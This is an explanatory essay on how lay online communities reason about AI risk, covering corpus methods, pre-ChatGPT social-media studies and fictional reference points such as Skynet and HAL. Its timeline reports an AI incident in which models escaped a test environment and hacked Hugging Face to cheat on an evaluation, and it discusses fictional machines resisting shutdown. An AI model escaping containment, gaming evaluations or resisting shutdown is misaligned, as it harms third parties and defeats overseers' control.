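# How online communities' reasoning about AI risk changed after ChatGPT

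## What is compared, and how online talk about AI risk is measured

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language. People had already argued online about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) for many years, but few of them had used a system that could write an essay or respond to their arguments. Within months, people with no special training were discussing those dangers based on their daily use of ChatGPT. The dangers range from wrong answers and fraud to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

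Far more people now talk about AI, but that doesn't show whether ordinary people's reasoning about its dangers has changed. Polls provide limited evidence about the years before ChatGPT's launch. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the survey literature in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and found a shortage of good tracking studies, which put the same question to the public year after year. They used a database of surveys from 2014 to 2023, 52% of which date from 2022 and 2023. Polls also record which answers people chose, but usually not their reasoning.

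Online comments have roughly the opposite strengths. They are dated, and people give reasons in their own words, often using a reference point. This is a story, event or comparison that a commenter uses to explain what AI might do, such as Skynet, the hostile computer network in the Terminator films. A corpus study collects many such texts and counts or codes their contents. But commenters are self-selected, so even a perfect count describes only the people who chose to comment.

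### Who counts as lay

A lay community is an online group most of whose members do not work on AI or study its risks. Newspaper commenters are probably the clearest case, since they come for the news, and AI is only one of many subjects covered. Readers of r/Futurology, a forum about future technology on the discussion site Reddit, have chosen the subject but do not need to know how a language model works. Hacker News, a technology forum run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, is at best a borderline case because many of its users are programmers. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, is not a lay community because it had discussed AI catastrophe for more than a decade before ChatGPT, and some of its contributors work on the problem professionally. Hacker News and LessWrong are useful mainly as comparisons.

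Knowing about software is different from knowing the arguments about AI risk, so these groups can't be placed on a single scale. Technical experience is associated with support for AI. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2019 American survey in which 58% of people with computer science or programming experience supported developing AI, compared with 31% of people without it. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found large differences among them. Of those less familiar with the term "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors, 41% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. This is a correlation, and people who already worry may be the ones who learn the vocabulary. A programmer on Hacker News may therefore be familiar with AI as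 an engineer but know no more about the debate over its risks than someone commenting under a newspaper article.

The people who post in a forum also change over time. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) counted 89,346 different people behind 137,154 posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. The median user posted once, and on a typical day about half of the posts came from people who had never posted there before. Reddit users as a whole skew young, male, white and educated. "Lay" describes the typical member of such a group, but the writer of any one comment could still be a professor.

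### The dates

The public could try AI products before ChatGPT. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Twitter posts about ChatGPT, notes that the image generator DALL·E came earlier and drew much less discussion. The study attributes this to two differences: ChatGPT let people experience AI, which public debate had usually treated in the abstract, and OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft then brought the technology into widely used products. ChatGPT was also free at launch, when OpenAI (2022) presented it as a research preview to collect users' feedback.

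Later events matter too, since people kept reacting to new models and new news:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT. The forum r/ChatGPT opens the next day.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announces a one-sentence statement that the world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, as with nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
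- 13 May 2024: OpenAI releases GPT-4o, after which posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot become more common on r/ChatGPT.
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5, and many users protest at losing GPT-4o.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to cheat on an evaluation, as Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported. It is the best known of that summer's AI incidents. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes the company calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

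The first events on this list are so close together that it is hard to attribute a change to ChatGPT. Its launch and the extinction statement were only six months apart, so an argument that became common in the summer of 2023 could have spread because of the chatbot, GPT-4, or news coverage of famous scientists talking about extinction. Some of the richest data, from r/ChatGPT, also cannot support a before-and-after comparison because the subreddit has no posts from before ChatGPT.

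### Six failure models

People who agree that AI is dangerous may have quite different failure models, which are their often unstated ideas of how an AI system comes to cause harm. Six of these models are worth distinguishing.

| Failure model | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel machine | The machine awakens, resents its makers and turns on them | A defence computer becomes conscious, fears the off switch and attacks its operators |
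| Literal servant | The machine follows an order or rule to the letter, against what anyone meant | Told to reduce complaints at a hospital, a system deletes the complaints form |
| Goal-pursuer | The machine pursues a goal and treats people as obstacles, without malice | A system with a research task to finish locks out the engineers who plan to switch it off |
| Faulty tool | The machine simply gets things wrong | A chatbot suggests an almond cake to a cook who asked for nut-free recipes |
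| Misuse | The machine works, and a bad person uses it | A fraudster has a chatbot write emails in the style of a victim's bank |
| Owners' greed or haste | A company or government cuts corners | A firm skips its last safety tests to launch before a rival |

The rebel and the goal-pursuer look alike from outside, since both end in loss of control, where the system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. They differ in motive. A rebel needs feelings of some kind, while a goal-pursuer needs only a task and enough independence to remove whatever is in the way. Lay readers may react more to the independence than to the feelings. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), a set of experiments, found that seeing an AI as autonomous led people to see it as harmful. The literal servant differs from both because its trouble starts with the wording of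 the order, and better wording would have prevented it. A goal-pursuer could lock its makers out even if it understood them perfectly.

For the more everyday models, the best evidence on what people notice comes from *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026). They showed 960 Americans scenarios based on real incidents, 24 in all, each illustrating one of 12 "failure modes", meaning ways that systems actually break down rather than people's ideas of how they do. Participants were well aware of failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). They were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, when a developer collects data or decides to release a product. So when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, many commenters will probably describe a faulty tool, even if the cause was that its owner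 rushed.

One event can also fit several explanatory models. The Hugging Face break-in could be read as a rebellion, goal pursuit (the AI systems were trying to get a test score), an instruction taken too literally, or a company's carelessness with its own test environment. Counting comments about an incident therefore reveals little until someone works out which explanation each commenter had in mind.

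The six failure models do not cover everything people fear. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's 2019 analysis of fiction and non-fiction, as summarised by Dreksler and colleagues, found four basic fears about AI: dehumanisation, obsolescence, uprising and displacement. Only uprising clearly matches a failure model, because the other three are outcomes with no specified cause. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into causal chains, includes one in which people overuse AI, come to depend on it, and slowly lose the knowledge they need to maintain civilisation, even though nothing malfunctions and nobody behaves badly.

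### Ways of measuring

The easiest method is to count keywords. A researcher picks words such as "Skynet" or "extinction" and counts the comments that contain them, and anyone can repeat the count. But this method counts "calm down, this isn't Skynet" the same as "Skynet is coming", and it misses comments that describe a machine uprising without using any of the chosen words.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) illustrates how much a word count can miss, though it studied news articles rather than comments. Two annotators read 400 sentences containing danger-related language, half from before ChatGPT's launch and half from after, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger, neutral, or helping against it. One annotator found AI to be the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, while the other found 31% and 67.5%. A count of danger words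 would have treated all 400 sentences alike and missed this rough doubling. Much of the shift came from specific abuses such as AI-assisted fraud, so a sentence can present AI as the source of danger without expressing fear of the machine itself.

Researchers who use keywords have to know in advance what to look for. A topic model avoids this by grouping texts by the words or meanings they share, without preset categories. Dai and colleagues used a closely related method. Their software converted each post into numbers that represent its meaning, a second program searched those numbers for 128 recurring features, and a language model then named the features and labelled the posts. The researchers dropped 42 features as too generic, too rare or irrelevant to their purpose, and worked with the other 86. They also reran the search with a simpler grouping method, which reproduced 83 of the original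 128 features one for one, so the features are not just a product of the software they chose.

Such groups do not separate posts by point of view. One of the features on r/ChatGPT covers "societal collapse and existential-threat scenarios", and a post can belong there whether its author fears the scenario or is making fun of it. Dai and colleagues say explicitly that they do not study which perspectives the forum expresses.

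Sentiment scoring estimates attitude by placing each text on a scale from negative to positive. Dreksler and colleagues cite an analysis of almost seven million social media posts in which praise and criticism of GPT-4 were nearly equal, with slightly more criticism in most quarters of 2023. This result is hard to interpret because an angry post about a login failure lowers the score just as a post about extinction does, while a joke welcoming our robot overlords raises it.

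Human coding, in which trained readers assign each comment to a category, handles irony and unstated failure models best. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes it as often costly, slow and inconsistent between annotators. In the media study, the two annotators had only three categories to choose from and agreed more than 75% of the time, so they may have disagreed on almost one sentence in four. Small samples can also miss rare arguments. If one comment in a thousand makes a certain argument, a hand-coded sample of 400 will probably contain no example of it.

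Coding by a language model is therefore appealing, because a model can read every comment for very little money. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how this affects a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. The error rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65%, in some set-ups, for identifying ideology or the framing of an issue. Sorting comments by failure model is much more like identifying framing than detecting humour.

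The models Baumann and colleagues tested missed real differences more often than they produced false ones, so a before-and-after study that finds no change deserves as much suspicion as one that finds a dramatic change. The errors also need not cancel out. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that some models lean towards leniency and others towards neutral labels, which can make public opinion look milder than it is, and it warns that switching models mid-project may reverse a study's conclusion. A researcher who labelled comments from 2021 with one model and comments from 2026 with its successor could find a trend that doesn't exist. Newer models presumably do better than the ones Baumann and colleagues tested, but in their data higher accuracy reduced the problem without removing it. They also found that 100 human labels protected against false discoveries better than 100,000 machine labels.

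### Share and volume

An accurate count can support opposite conclusions about whether a point has become more common, depending on whether it is reported as volume (the number of comments that make the point) or share (the fraction of AI comments that make it). Suppose a forum had 1,000 comments about AI in a month before ChatGPT, and 100 of them mentioned Skynet. A year later, the monthly total was 20,000, and 500 mentioned Skynet. The volume of Skynet mentions grew fivefold, but their share fell from 10% to 2.5%.

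Perhaps nobody in this forum gave up the comparison. The old members may still write 1,000 comments a month, 100 of which mention Skynet, while newcomers write the other 19,000 and mention Skynet in 400 of them, or about 2%. That would be a composition effect, in which the average changes because different people are taking part.

Dai and colleagues track each topic's share of posts because the number of posts on r/ChatGPT varies so widely. They acknowledge that a surge of posts on one subject can make an unrelated one appear to shrink. In their data, the forum averaged 125 posts a day over three years and about 700 a day in the week after GPT-5 came out. A topic with a steady number of posts would have lost around four fifths of its share that week. They add that people tend to post what they find new or upsetting. Skynet jokes may therefore become less common because people are less afraid,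 or because everyone has already heard them.

The trend also depends on which comments make up the total. Suppose that 400 of the invented forum's original 1,000 comments concerned danger of any kind, and that a year later only 1,000 of the 20,000 do, because most newcomers want help with homework. Skynet's share of all AI comments has fallen from 10% to 2.5%, even though its share of the comments about danger has doubled from 25% to 50%.

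## Twitter, Reddit and YouTube before 2022

When ChatGPT appeared, Twitter users had been discussing AI as a possible end of humanity for about eight years. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2020) used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when users began to connect AI with risk, mostly existential risk. They found that the idea became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, and they attribute the rise to public statements by experts rather than to any actual disaster.

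### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Their explanation relies on the social amplification of risk, a 1988 theory of why public alarm about a hazard can be much larger or smaller than the harm it has done. The theory holds that people rarely experience a hazard first hand and mostly hear about it from scientists, officials, journalists and friends, who each leave something out and add their own interpretation. Along the way, the sense of danger can grow (amplification) or shrink (attenuation). People then act on it, which can lead to lawsuits, new rules or a loss of trust in institutions. A minor accident at a nuclear plant, for example, can do more damage to the whole nuclear industry than to the people living nearby.

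AI is an unusual case for the theory because the feared event had not happened. The chain began when well-known people warned that it might. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI scientist Stuart Russell and two colleagues published an article in The Independent, prompted by the release of the film Transcendence. They argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history", according to a University of Nottingham blog. In August Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Entrepreneur, *Elon Musk*). In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*).

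Hawking followed on 2 December, saying that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He argued that such a system would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot and expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the media that month as "buzzing" with the idea of an existential threat, and attributed this partly to a new book on superintelligence by the Oxford professor Nick Bostrom.

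The warnings then reached Reddit directly. Early in 2015 Hawking, Musk and others signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. In July, Fortune (2015) announced that Hawking would answer Reddit users' questions about the letter. The session drew over 9,000 questions in a week, making it the third-largest of its kind in the site's history, according to KSL's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA*. Hutt (2016) reported in *Bill Gates on Reddit* that Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates told Reddit users in March 2016 that he agreed with Musk and Hawking.

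The dates fit Neri and Cozman's account but do not prove it. Two of the warnings came months before the change on Twitter, so either the statements had to accumulate or press coverage caused much of the change. Neri and Cozman can show when the talk changed and who had recently spoken, but tracing how the message spread would take a network analysis, which they leave to a further study. "Experts" is also a loose term here, since Russell worked on AI but Hawking was a physicist and Musk ran car and rocket companies. If these people changed what Twitter users were afraid of, their fame probably mattered more than their expertise.

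The other half of the claim, that accidents did not drive the fear, is easier to accept. One such accident happened on Twitter itself in March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with users. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay sent over 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, ranging from harmless fun to "full Nazi". Neri and Cozman's data cover this episode, yet over the whole period the image of AI risk remained mostly existential. Tay was a good example of a faulty tool, or of misuse by the people who taught it Nazi slogans, but it did not show how humanity might end.

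Newspapers had begun to report the fear earlier. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) used paid annotators to label more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI published in the New York Times between 1986 and 2016. The share of AI articles that expressed worry about losing control of AI more than tripled from the 1980s, but such worry remained rare, with 231 mentions in thirty years. Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. A 2009 article quoted in the study described computer scientists debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control, five years before Hawking and Musk made the argument famous.

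Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the newspaper labels and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". The share of posts expressing a fear of losing control of AI followed the same upward trend as in the newspaper. Roughly one in five of the posts it flagged did not express that fear, and a program trained on journalists' prose may miss how Reddit users express it. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the change was limited to Twitter.

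Most talk about AI was not about its risks, although extinction dominated the talk that was. *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017) compared ordinary Twitter users and experts who posted about AI. Both groups were positive about AI overall, though the experts were more negative than ordinary users. Ordinary users worried more about how automation would affect the future. These results are compatible with Neri and Cozman's finding because *Tweeting AI* examined discussion of AI in general, while their finding concerned discussion of its risks. A user may tweet mostly about useful gadgets, sometimes about jobs, and mention extinction only when discussing AI's dangers.

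The evidence from Twitter is thinner after 2018. In *Balancing risks and benefits*, Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin (2025) combined questionnaires, the first from 2018, with an automated analysis of posts on X (formerly Twitter). They focused on privacy, cybersecurity, trust in government management and the acceptance of online devices, so their work does not settle whether talk of extinction grew or faded in the last years before ChatGPT.

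### "AI" and "robot" on Reddit

The largest study of Reddit in this period, *Emotional talk about robotic technologies on Reddit* by Savela, Garcia and colleagues (2021), deals with emotion. They searched the site's archive in March 2019 for comments containing "AI", "robot", "automation", "bot", "intelligent agent" or "software agent". They kept about 2.8 million comments with "AI" and 3.4 million with "robot", written between January 2006 and October 2018. The comments came from 2.8 million accounts in 137,344 subreddits, and the biggest single source was AskReddit, a forum for questions on any subject, so the sample is less specialist than most samples of online talk.

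Savela and colleagues scored the comments with VADER, a program that combines a dictionary of pleasant and unpleasant words with rules for things such as negation. Scores range from −1 to 1, and the researchers counted a comment as positive above 0.05, negative below −0.05 and neutral in between.

| | Comments with "AI" | Comments with "robot" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 57% | 51% |
| Neutral | 9% | 18% |
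| Negative | 34% | 31% |

Comments about AI were more often positive and more often negative than comments about robots. They were half as likely to be neutral, perhaps because people often mention robots in passing but tend to mention AI when they have an opinion about it. Comments about AI and robots were less favorable overall than comments about the other four terms, of which 63% to 74% were positive and 19% to 28% negative.

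Savela and colleagues then checked which subjects were associated with a positive tone, using ready-made lists of words about work, home, leisure, money, power and time. When the share of words about power was ten percentage points higher, comments about AI were 7.6 percentage points less likely to be positive, and comments about robots 3.5 points less likely. Words about the home were also associated with a less positive tone, while words about leisure, money and work were associated with a more positive one. The researchers concluded that people find robots and especially AI threatening because these technologies endanger human authority over technology.

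A word list is limited evidence for that conclusion, because complaints about an employer's power over workers use the same vocabulary as fears of machines ruling people, and "not positive" includes neutral comments. The result for words about the future may be more informative. Comments about AI and robots were more likely to be positive when they included such words (by 6.6 and 3.0 points on the same scale), but comments about automation were 6.5 points less likely to be positive. Reddit users seem to have used the word "automation" for some of their gloomier expectations, so a researcher who searched only for "AI" would miss much of the worry about jobs that Manikonda and Kambhampati found among ordinary Twitter users.

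The scores are rough. Savela and colleagues had 539 people rate a sample of 500 comments about robots and AI. The program and the human raters agreed on whether a comment was positive in 61% of cases, a kappa of 0.22, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The search also did not separate different meanings of "AI". Video game players use the term for the computer-controlled characters they play against, so a complaint about a stupid opponent adds to the negative comments about AI. The 34% in the table is therefore not an estimate of how many commenters feared AI.

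Topics are easier to track over time in forums devoted to AI. In *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit*, Yang, Han and Diesner (2025) applied a topic model to 26 AI-related subreddits from 2005 to early 2023 and grouped the topics by how discussion of them changed. Some topics, such as self-driving cars, were vanishing. Discussion of the metaverse, a proposed network of virtual worlds, rose and then fell. The replacement of workers was emerging as a topic, and one labeled "Civilization and AI" was resurgent, having faded earlier.

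Yang and colleagues also found that conversations about vanishing and short-lived topics lacked dispersion, depth and controversy, while most emerging and resurgent topics scored higher on at least one of these measures. The subjects closest to AI risk thus tended to be the ones that people argued about. But the study period ends a few months after ChatGPT's launch, so some topics may look new or resurgent partly because of those months.

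### Reactions to robots on video

Before 2022 most people had no capable chatbot to talk to, but they could watch videos of robots and react to them. Many reacted to Spot, a dog-sized, four-legged robot that the American company Boston Dynamics publicised through short films of it climbing stairs, dancing or opening doors. Researchers studied 88,970 English-language tweets about Spot and its predecessors, written between 2007 and 2020, and summarised the results in The Conversation. They excluded retweets so that a single popular joke would not dominate the sample.

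These researchers also started with VADER scores. Positive tweets outnumbered negative ones in 103 of the 117 months with data. Tone depended heavily on recent videos and news. In February 2018, when the company released a video of two Spots working together to get through a closed door, 35.5% of tweets were negative and 28.0% positive. In April 2020, when news reports showed Spot helping hospitals assess patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, 55.8% were positive. The company released a new video in eight of the ten busiest months.

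When the researchers read the most common emotional words in context, they concluded that the scores were too positive. People often called the robots awesome and terrifying in the same tweet, and the two words partly cancelled out. Sarcasm caused a worse problem. One person tweeted about herds of robot dogs roaming the Earth after the era of human dominance, and the program scored the tweet as positive because it began with "Great, just great". The researchers did not count jokes or fearful tweets, but they describe dark humour and sarcasm as recurring throughout the collection.

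Some of the gloomy tweets were also quotations. The word "doomed" appeared 300 times, and 154 of those uses were in tweets quoting the line "Let's face it, we're doomed" from an article on the technology site Engadget. The line was a journalist's joke about extinction, and its spread is a small example of the amplification that Neri and Cozman describe. It is impossible to tell from the tweets whether any of the readers who shared it were frightened.

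Many of the fears were about people as much as machines. Twitter users suspected that the military would buy the robots, pointed out that somebody could attach a gun or a bomb to one, and asked why Google, which owned Boston Dynamics for several years, wanted robots at all. They also brought up the killer robots of film and television, which hunt people without anybody's orders. Some viewers felt sorry for the robots instead. Kuster's *I saw it on YouTube* recounts that when Boston Dynamics showed its staff kicking Spot in 2015 to demonstrate its balance, outraged viewers told the company to stop. This sympathy assumes that the machine has feelings, as does the fear that a machine will be resentful.

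In *Public Perception of Android Robots*, Vlachos and Tan (2018) collected 10,301 YouTube comments under four videos of androids, robots built to look like people. Almost two thirds of the comments came from one video, of the robot Sophia. They used a topic model to sort the vocabulary into three groups. They named the first "human-robot relationships", because words such as "love" and "sex" set it apart, and the second "technical specifications". The third, "the science fiction valley", included "creepy", "kill", "job" and "Skynet". Its name alludes to the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that robots become unsettling when they look almost but not quite human.

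Their word counts suggest that open fear was a minority reaction. "Creepy" appeared 336 times, "kill" in 263 comments and "job" in 178, which is about 3% of the comments or less in each case. However, keyword counts are a poor measure of fear. Vlachos and Tan kept humorous and ironic comments in, reasoning that people would also joke if they met an android in person, and did not code them separately. They took the videos' 22,503 likes and 3,306 dislikes as a sign that commenters were optimistic, but most people who click a button never comment, and people can like a video of a robot that disturbs them.

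Human coders found a similar combination. *The Public's Perception of Humanlike Robots* (Strait, Aguillon et al., 2017) examined comments on 24 YouTube videos of robots, from plainly mechanical ones to close copies of people. Commenters expressed unease about robots that looked too human and a general fear of a "technology takeover", and they often made sexual remarks about robots with female features. The worries about appearance and takeover are separate, since redesigning a robot's face would address only the first.

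### What the arguments looked like

None of these studies counted failure models. In the recorded remarks, people typically reacted to a video or headline in a few words, naming a fictional machine or a killing. They often joked about the danger and seldom explained why the machine would attack. The rebel machine was probably the most visible failure model, since so much of the vocabulary came from films, but that is an inference from words like "Skynet". Misuse and distrust of the owners are easier to identify in the tweets about Spot, because people explicitly described a robot that works while an army or a large company decides what it is for.

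Hawking's question session on Reddit contains longer arguments, which show how people reasoned when they had room to. Live Science's *Stephen Hawking on Reddit* invited readers to ask about "Terminators, Cylons or other human-robot hybrids" and said the questions other users liked best would go to Hawking. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reprinted six of the questions with the answers. Users and then Hawking selected the questions, and the questioners included a teacher of AI, a recent graduate in the subject and a biologist, so the six are not a representative sample of Reddit.

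The teacher said that students repeatedly brought up the Terminator in class discussions. The teacher thought the real danger was that complicated code behaves unpredictably in unusual cases, because software has no motives and optimises whatever function people wrote for it, regardless of the consequences. This view combines two ideas of AI, the faulty tool and the literal servant. Another user asked about mass unemployment, and a third asked whether a creature could ever be more intelligent than its creator.

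The remaining three doubted the danger. The graduate thought a "conscious" system able to threaten humanity was nowhere near. The biologist argued that living things compete because evolution selected them for reproduction, so a designed machine would have no reason to take over. Another user asked whether an AI would have a drive to survive, and whether it would be a threat without one. All three assumed that a machine would need something like an animal's inner life to be dangerous. People who feared a rebel machine assumed this too, but sceptics could use the same assumption to dismiss the risk by saying that computers have no urges or resentment.

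Hawking rejected the assumption, telling the teacher that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He compared humanity to ants whose hill is flooded for a hydroelectric project by an engineer who does not hate ants. He told the biologist that a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its goal, because both would help it reach that goal. He was describing the goal-pursuer to a large lay audience seven years before ChatGPT.

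It is unknown how many readers accepted that explanation. Musk's remark about the biggest existential threat and Hawking's about the end of the human race were both short enough to tweet, but neither described how the end would come. People could share them whether they imagined a machine that hated its makers or one that destroyed them incidentally, as in the flooded anthill analogy.

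## Films and novels as reference points: Terminator, Asimov and the Cylons

A commenter who writes "Skynet" rarely retells the plot, so readers fill it in from memory. These films and novels are fairly specific about why the machine attacks, but people often remember the plots differently. It is therefore risky to infer from a single name how a commenter thinks AI could go wrong.

### What happens in the stories

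In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet is a computer system that runs America's defences and starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. A soldier from the future explains that it "saw all people as a threat", not only the enemy. *Terminator 2* (1991) makes the machine a little more sympathetic. The military hands its strategic decisions to Skynet, which learns quickly and becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, so Skynet fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home.

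Neither explanation mentions hatred, as skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out in 2022, although the usual summary is that Skynet comes to hate humanity. Skynet's awakening fits the rebel machine, but its motive is closer to that of the goal-pursuer. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias reads the first film as one in which Skynet had some instruction to eliminate threats and decided that everyone was a threat, which would make it a literal servant. The dialogue is consistent with all of these readings.

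HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew after two astronauts discuss shutting it down. HAL believes a shutdown would endanger the mission, so it too behaves like a goal-pursuer. Arthur C. Clarke's novel and the sequel *2010* trace the trouble further back to HAL's orders, as with a literal servant. The mission's planners had ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew, which conflicted with its basic job of reporting accurately.

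Popular versions of HAL's story tend to leave out the orders it was given. In *The Terminator Scenario*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, a poster describes HAL as "tiptoeing into sentience" because it is so complex. The same poster concludes that the first AIs in science fiction generally just happen, without anyone building them. Yet in *Terminator 2* a company builds Skynet for the military, and only its self-awareness is unexpected.

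Isaac Asimov introduced his Three Laws of Robotics in the 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. In the story, two men on Mercury casually order an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. At a certain distance from the pool, the weak order and the robot's strong self-protection balance, so it runs in circles. The robot is a clear example of a literal servant because it is following its rules and bears no malice.

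People still cite the Laws as a safety measure. Yglesias calls them Asimov's proposed solution to the alignment problem, that of making an AI pursue what people want, although many of Asimov's plots depend on the Laws going wrong. He quotes a researcher who objects that a robot following the First Law strictly would have to intervene against the slightest risk of the slightest harm, while a robot following it loosely would need human judgement to know when it applied. Such rules also depend on the machine staying as its makers built it. Bess, in *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, imagines a robot that redesigns itself beyond recognition within weeks. A law in the original design might not survive the changes.

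The Cylons are the clearest rebel machines of the four. In the *Battlestar Galactica* series that began in 2003, humans build the Cylons as workers and soldiers. The Cylons revolt, leave after a truce, and return forty years later to destroy the human colonies with nuclear weapons. In the original 1978 series, an extinct reptilian species built them. Only the later version puts some of the blame on their human makers. It also suggests treating the machines better as a remedy, but that would not stop a machine that is only pursuing a goal.

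### Do the stories shape beliefs?

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in the spring of 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. They asked about 15 films, television series and games, including the Terminator franchise, *2001*, *I, Robot* and *The Matrix*, but not *Battlestar Galactica*. For Terminator, 35% called the portrayal of AI realistic and 48.5% called it unrealistic, while 51% called the portrayal in *I, Robot* realistic. Only 35% thought the Terminator films portrayed AI negatively, and 40% thought the portrayal was mixed, perhaps because the hero of the second film is a reprogrammed Terminator.

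When asked to tick what AI can do, 624 people chose "replace human jobs", 228 "take over the world" and 87 "feel emotion". At least 141 people ticked world takeover without ticking emotion. Some may have answered carelessly, but the result suggests that fear of a takeover doesn't always depend on imagining a resentful machine.

Nader and colleagues found no significant association between getting information about AI from entertainment and believing AI could take over the world. They did find associations with how realistic people considered AI in entertainment to be. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts. Those for optimism and relationships include only people who took a side.

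| Belief | Finds AI in entertainment realistic | Finds it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |
| Could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |

People who found the stories realistic were more hopeful about AI and much more open to an AI companion. Nader and colleagues also report that they were more likely to see AI as an apocalyptic robot, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005) but the smallest in the table. A standard test on these two groups alone gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the published result may depend on the people who had no firm view of the films. The direction of influence is also unclear, because someone who already likes the idea of an AI companion may find a film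 about one more convincing.

Before the survey, the researchers showed clips from *Terminator 2* and other films to groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. Only one participant thought a doomsday scenario was realistic. This person described an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" that would accidentally ruin the world while trying to optimise some product, a scenario nothing like *Terminator 2*. Participants more often worried about bias, privacy and surveillance.

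The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young ran an experiment to test whether science fiction affects opinion about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They described it at Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current affairs. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several that featured killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Carpenter and Young also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" increased opposition.

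Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the most devoted viewers of science fiction films were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the film questions came first. When respondents explained their views in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons and few mentioned science fiction.

This is good evidence that campaigners did not create the opposition by saying "killer robots". It is weaker evidence about the effect of the films themselves, because nearly everyone in the sample had grown up with them and a list of titles adds little to that exposure. The exception for devoted viewers also matters for online comments, because people who bring up Skynet in a forum probably resemble those viewers more than they resemble the average American. But Carpenter and Young could not experimentally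 vary how much science fiction people had watched over their lives, so some other trait of devoted viewers may explain their opposition.

A familiar film can also make people take AI less seriously. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a focus-group study on AI in health care, quotes a member of the public who first learned about AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and took it for "a fantasy world".

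### Is Terminator a fair comparison?

People who worry about existential risk have long disagreed about whether the association with *Terminator* helps them. The argument intensified in the spring of 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT, in response to a March 2021 podcast. In it, Yglesias asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the threat in *Terminator 2* was real. Piper answered that AI risk doesn't look much like *Terminator*, and that stories about robots that loathe humanity had damaged work on the subject by making it seem ridiculous.

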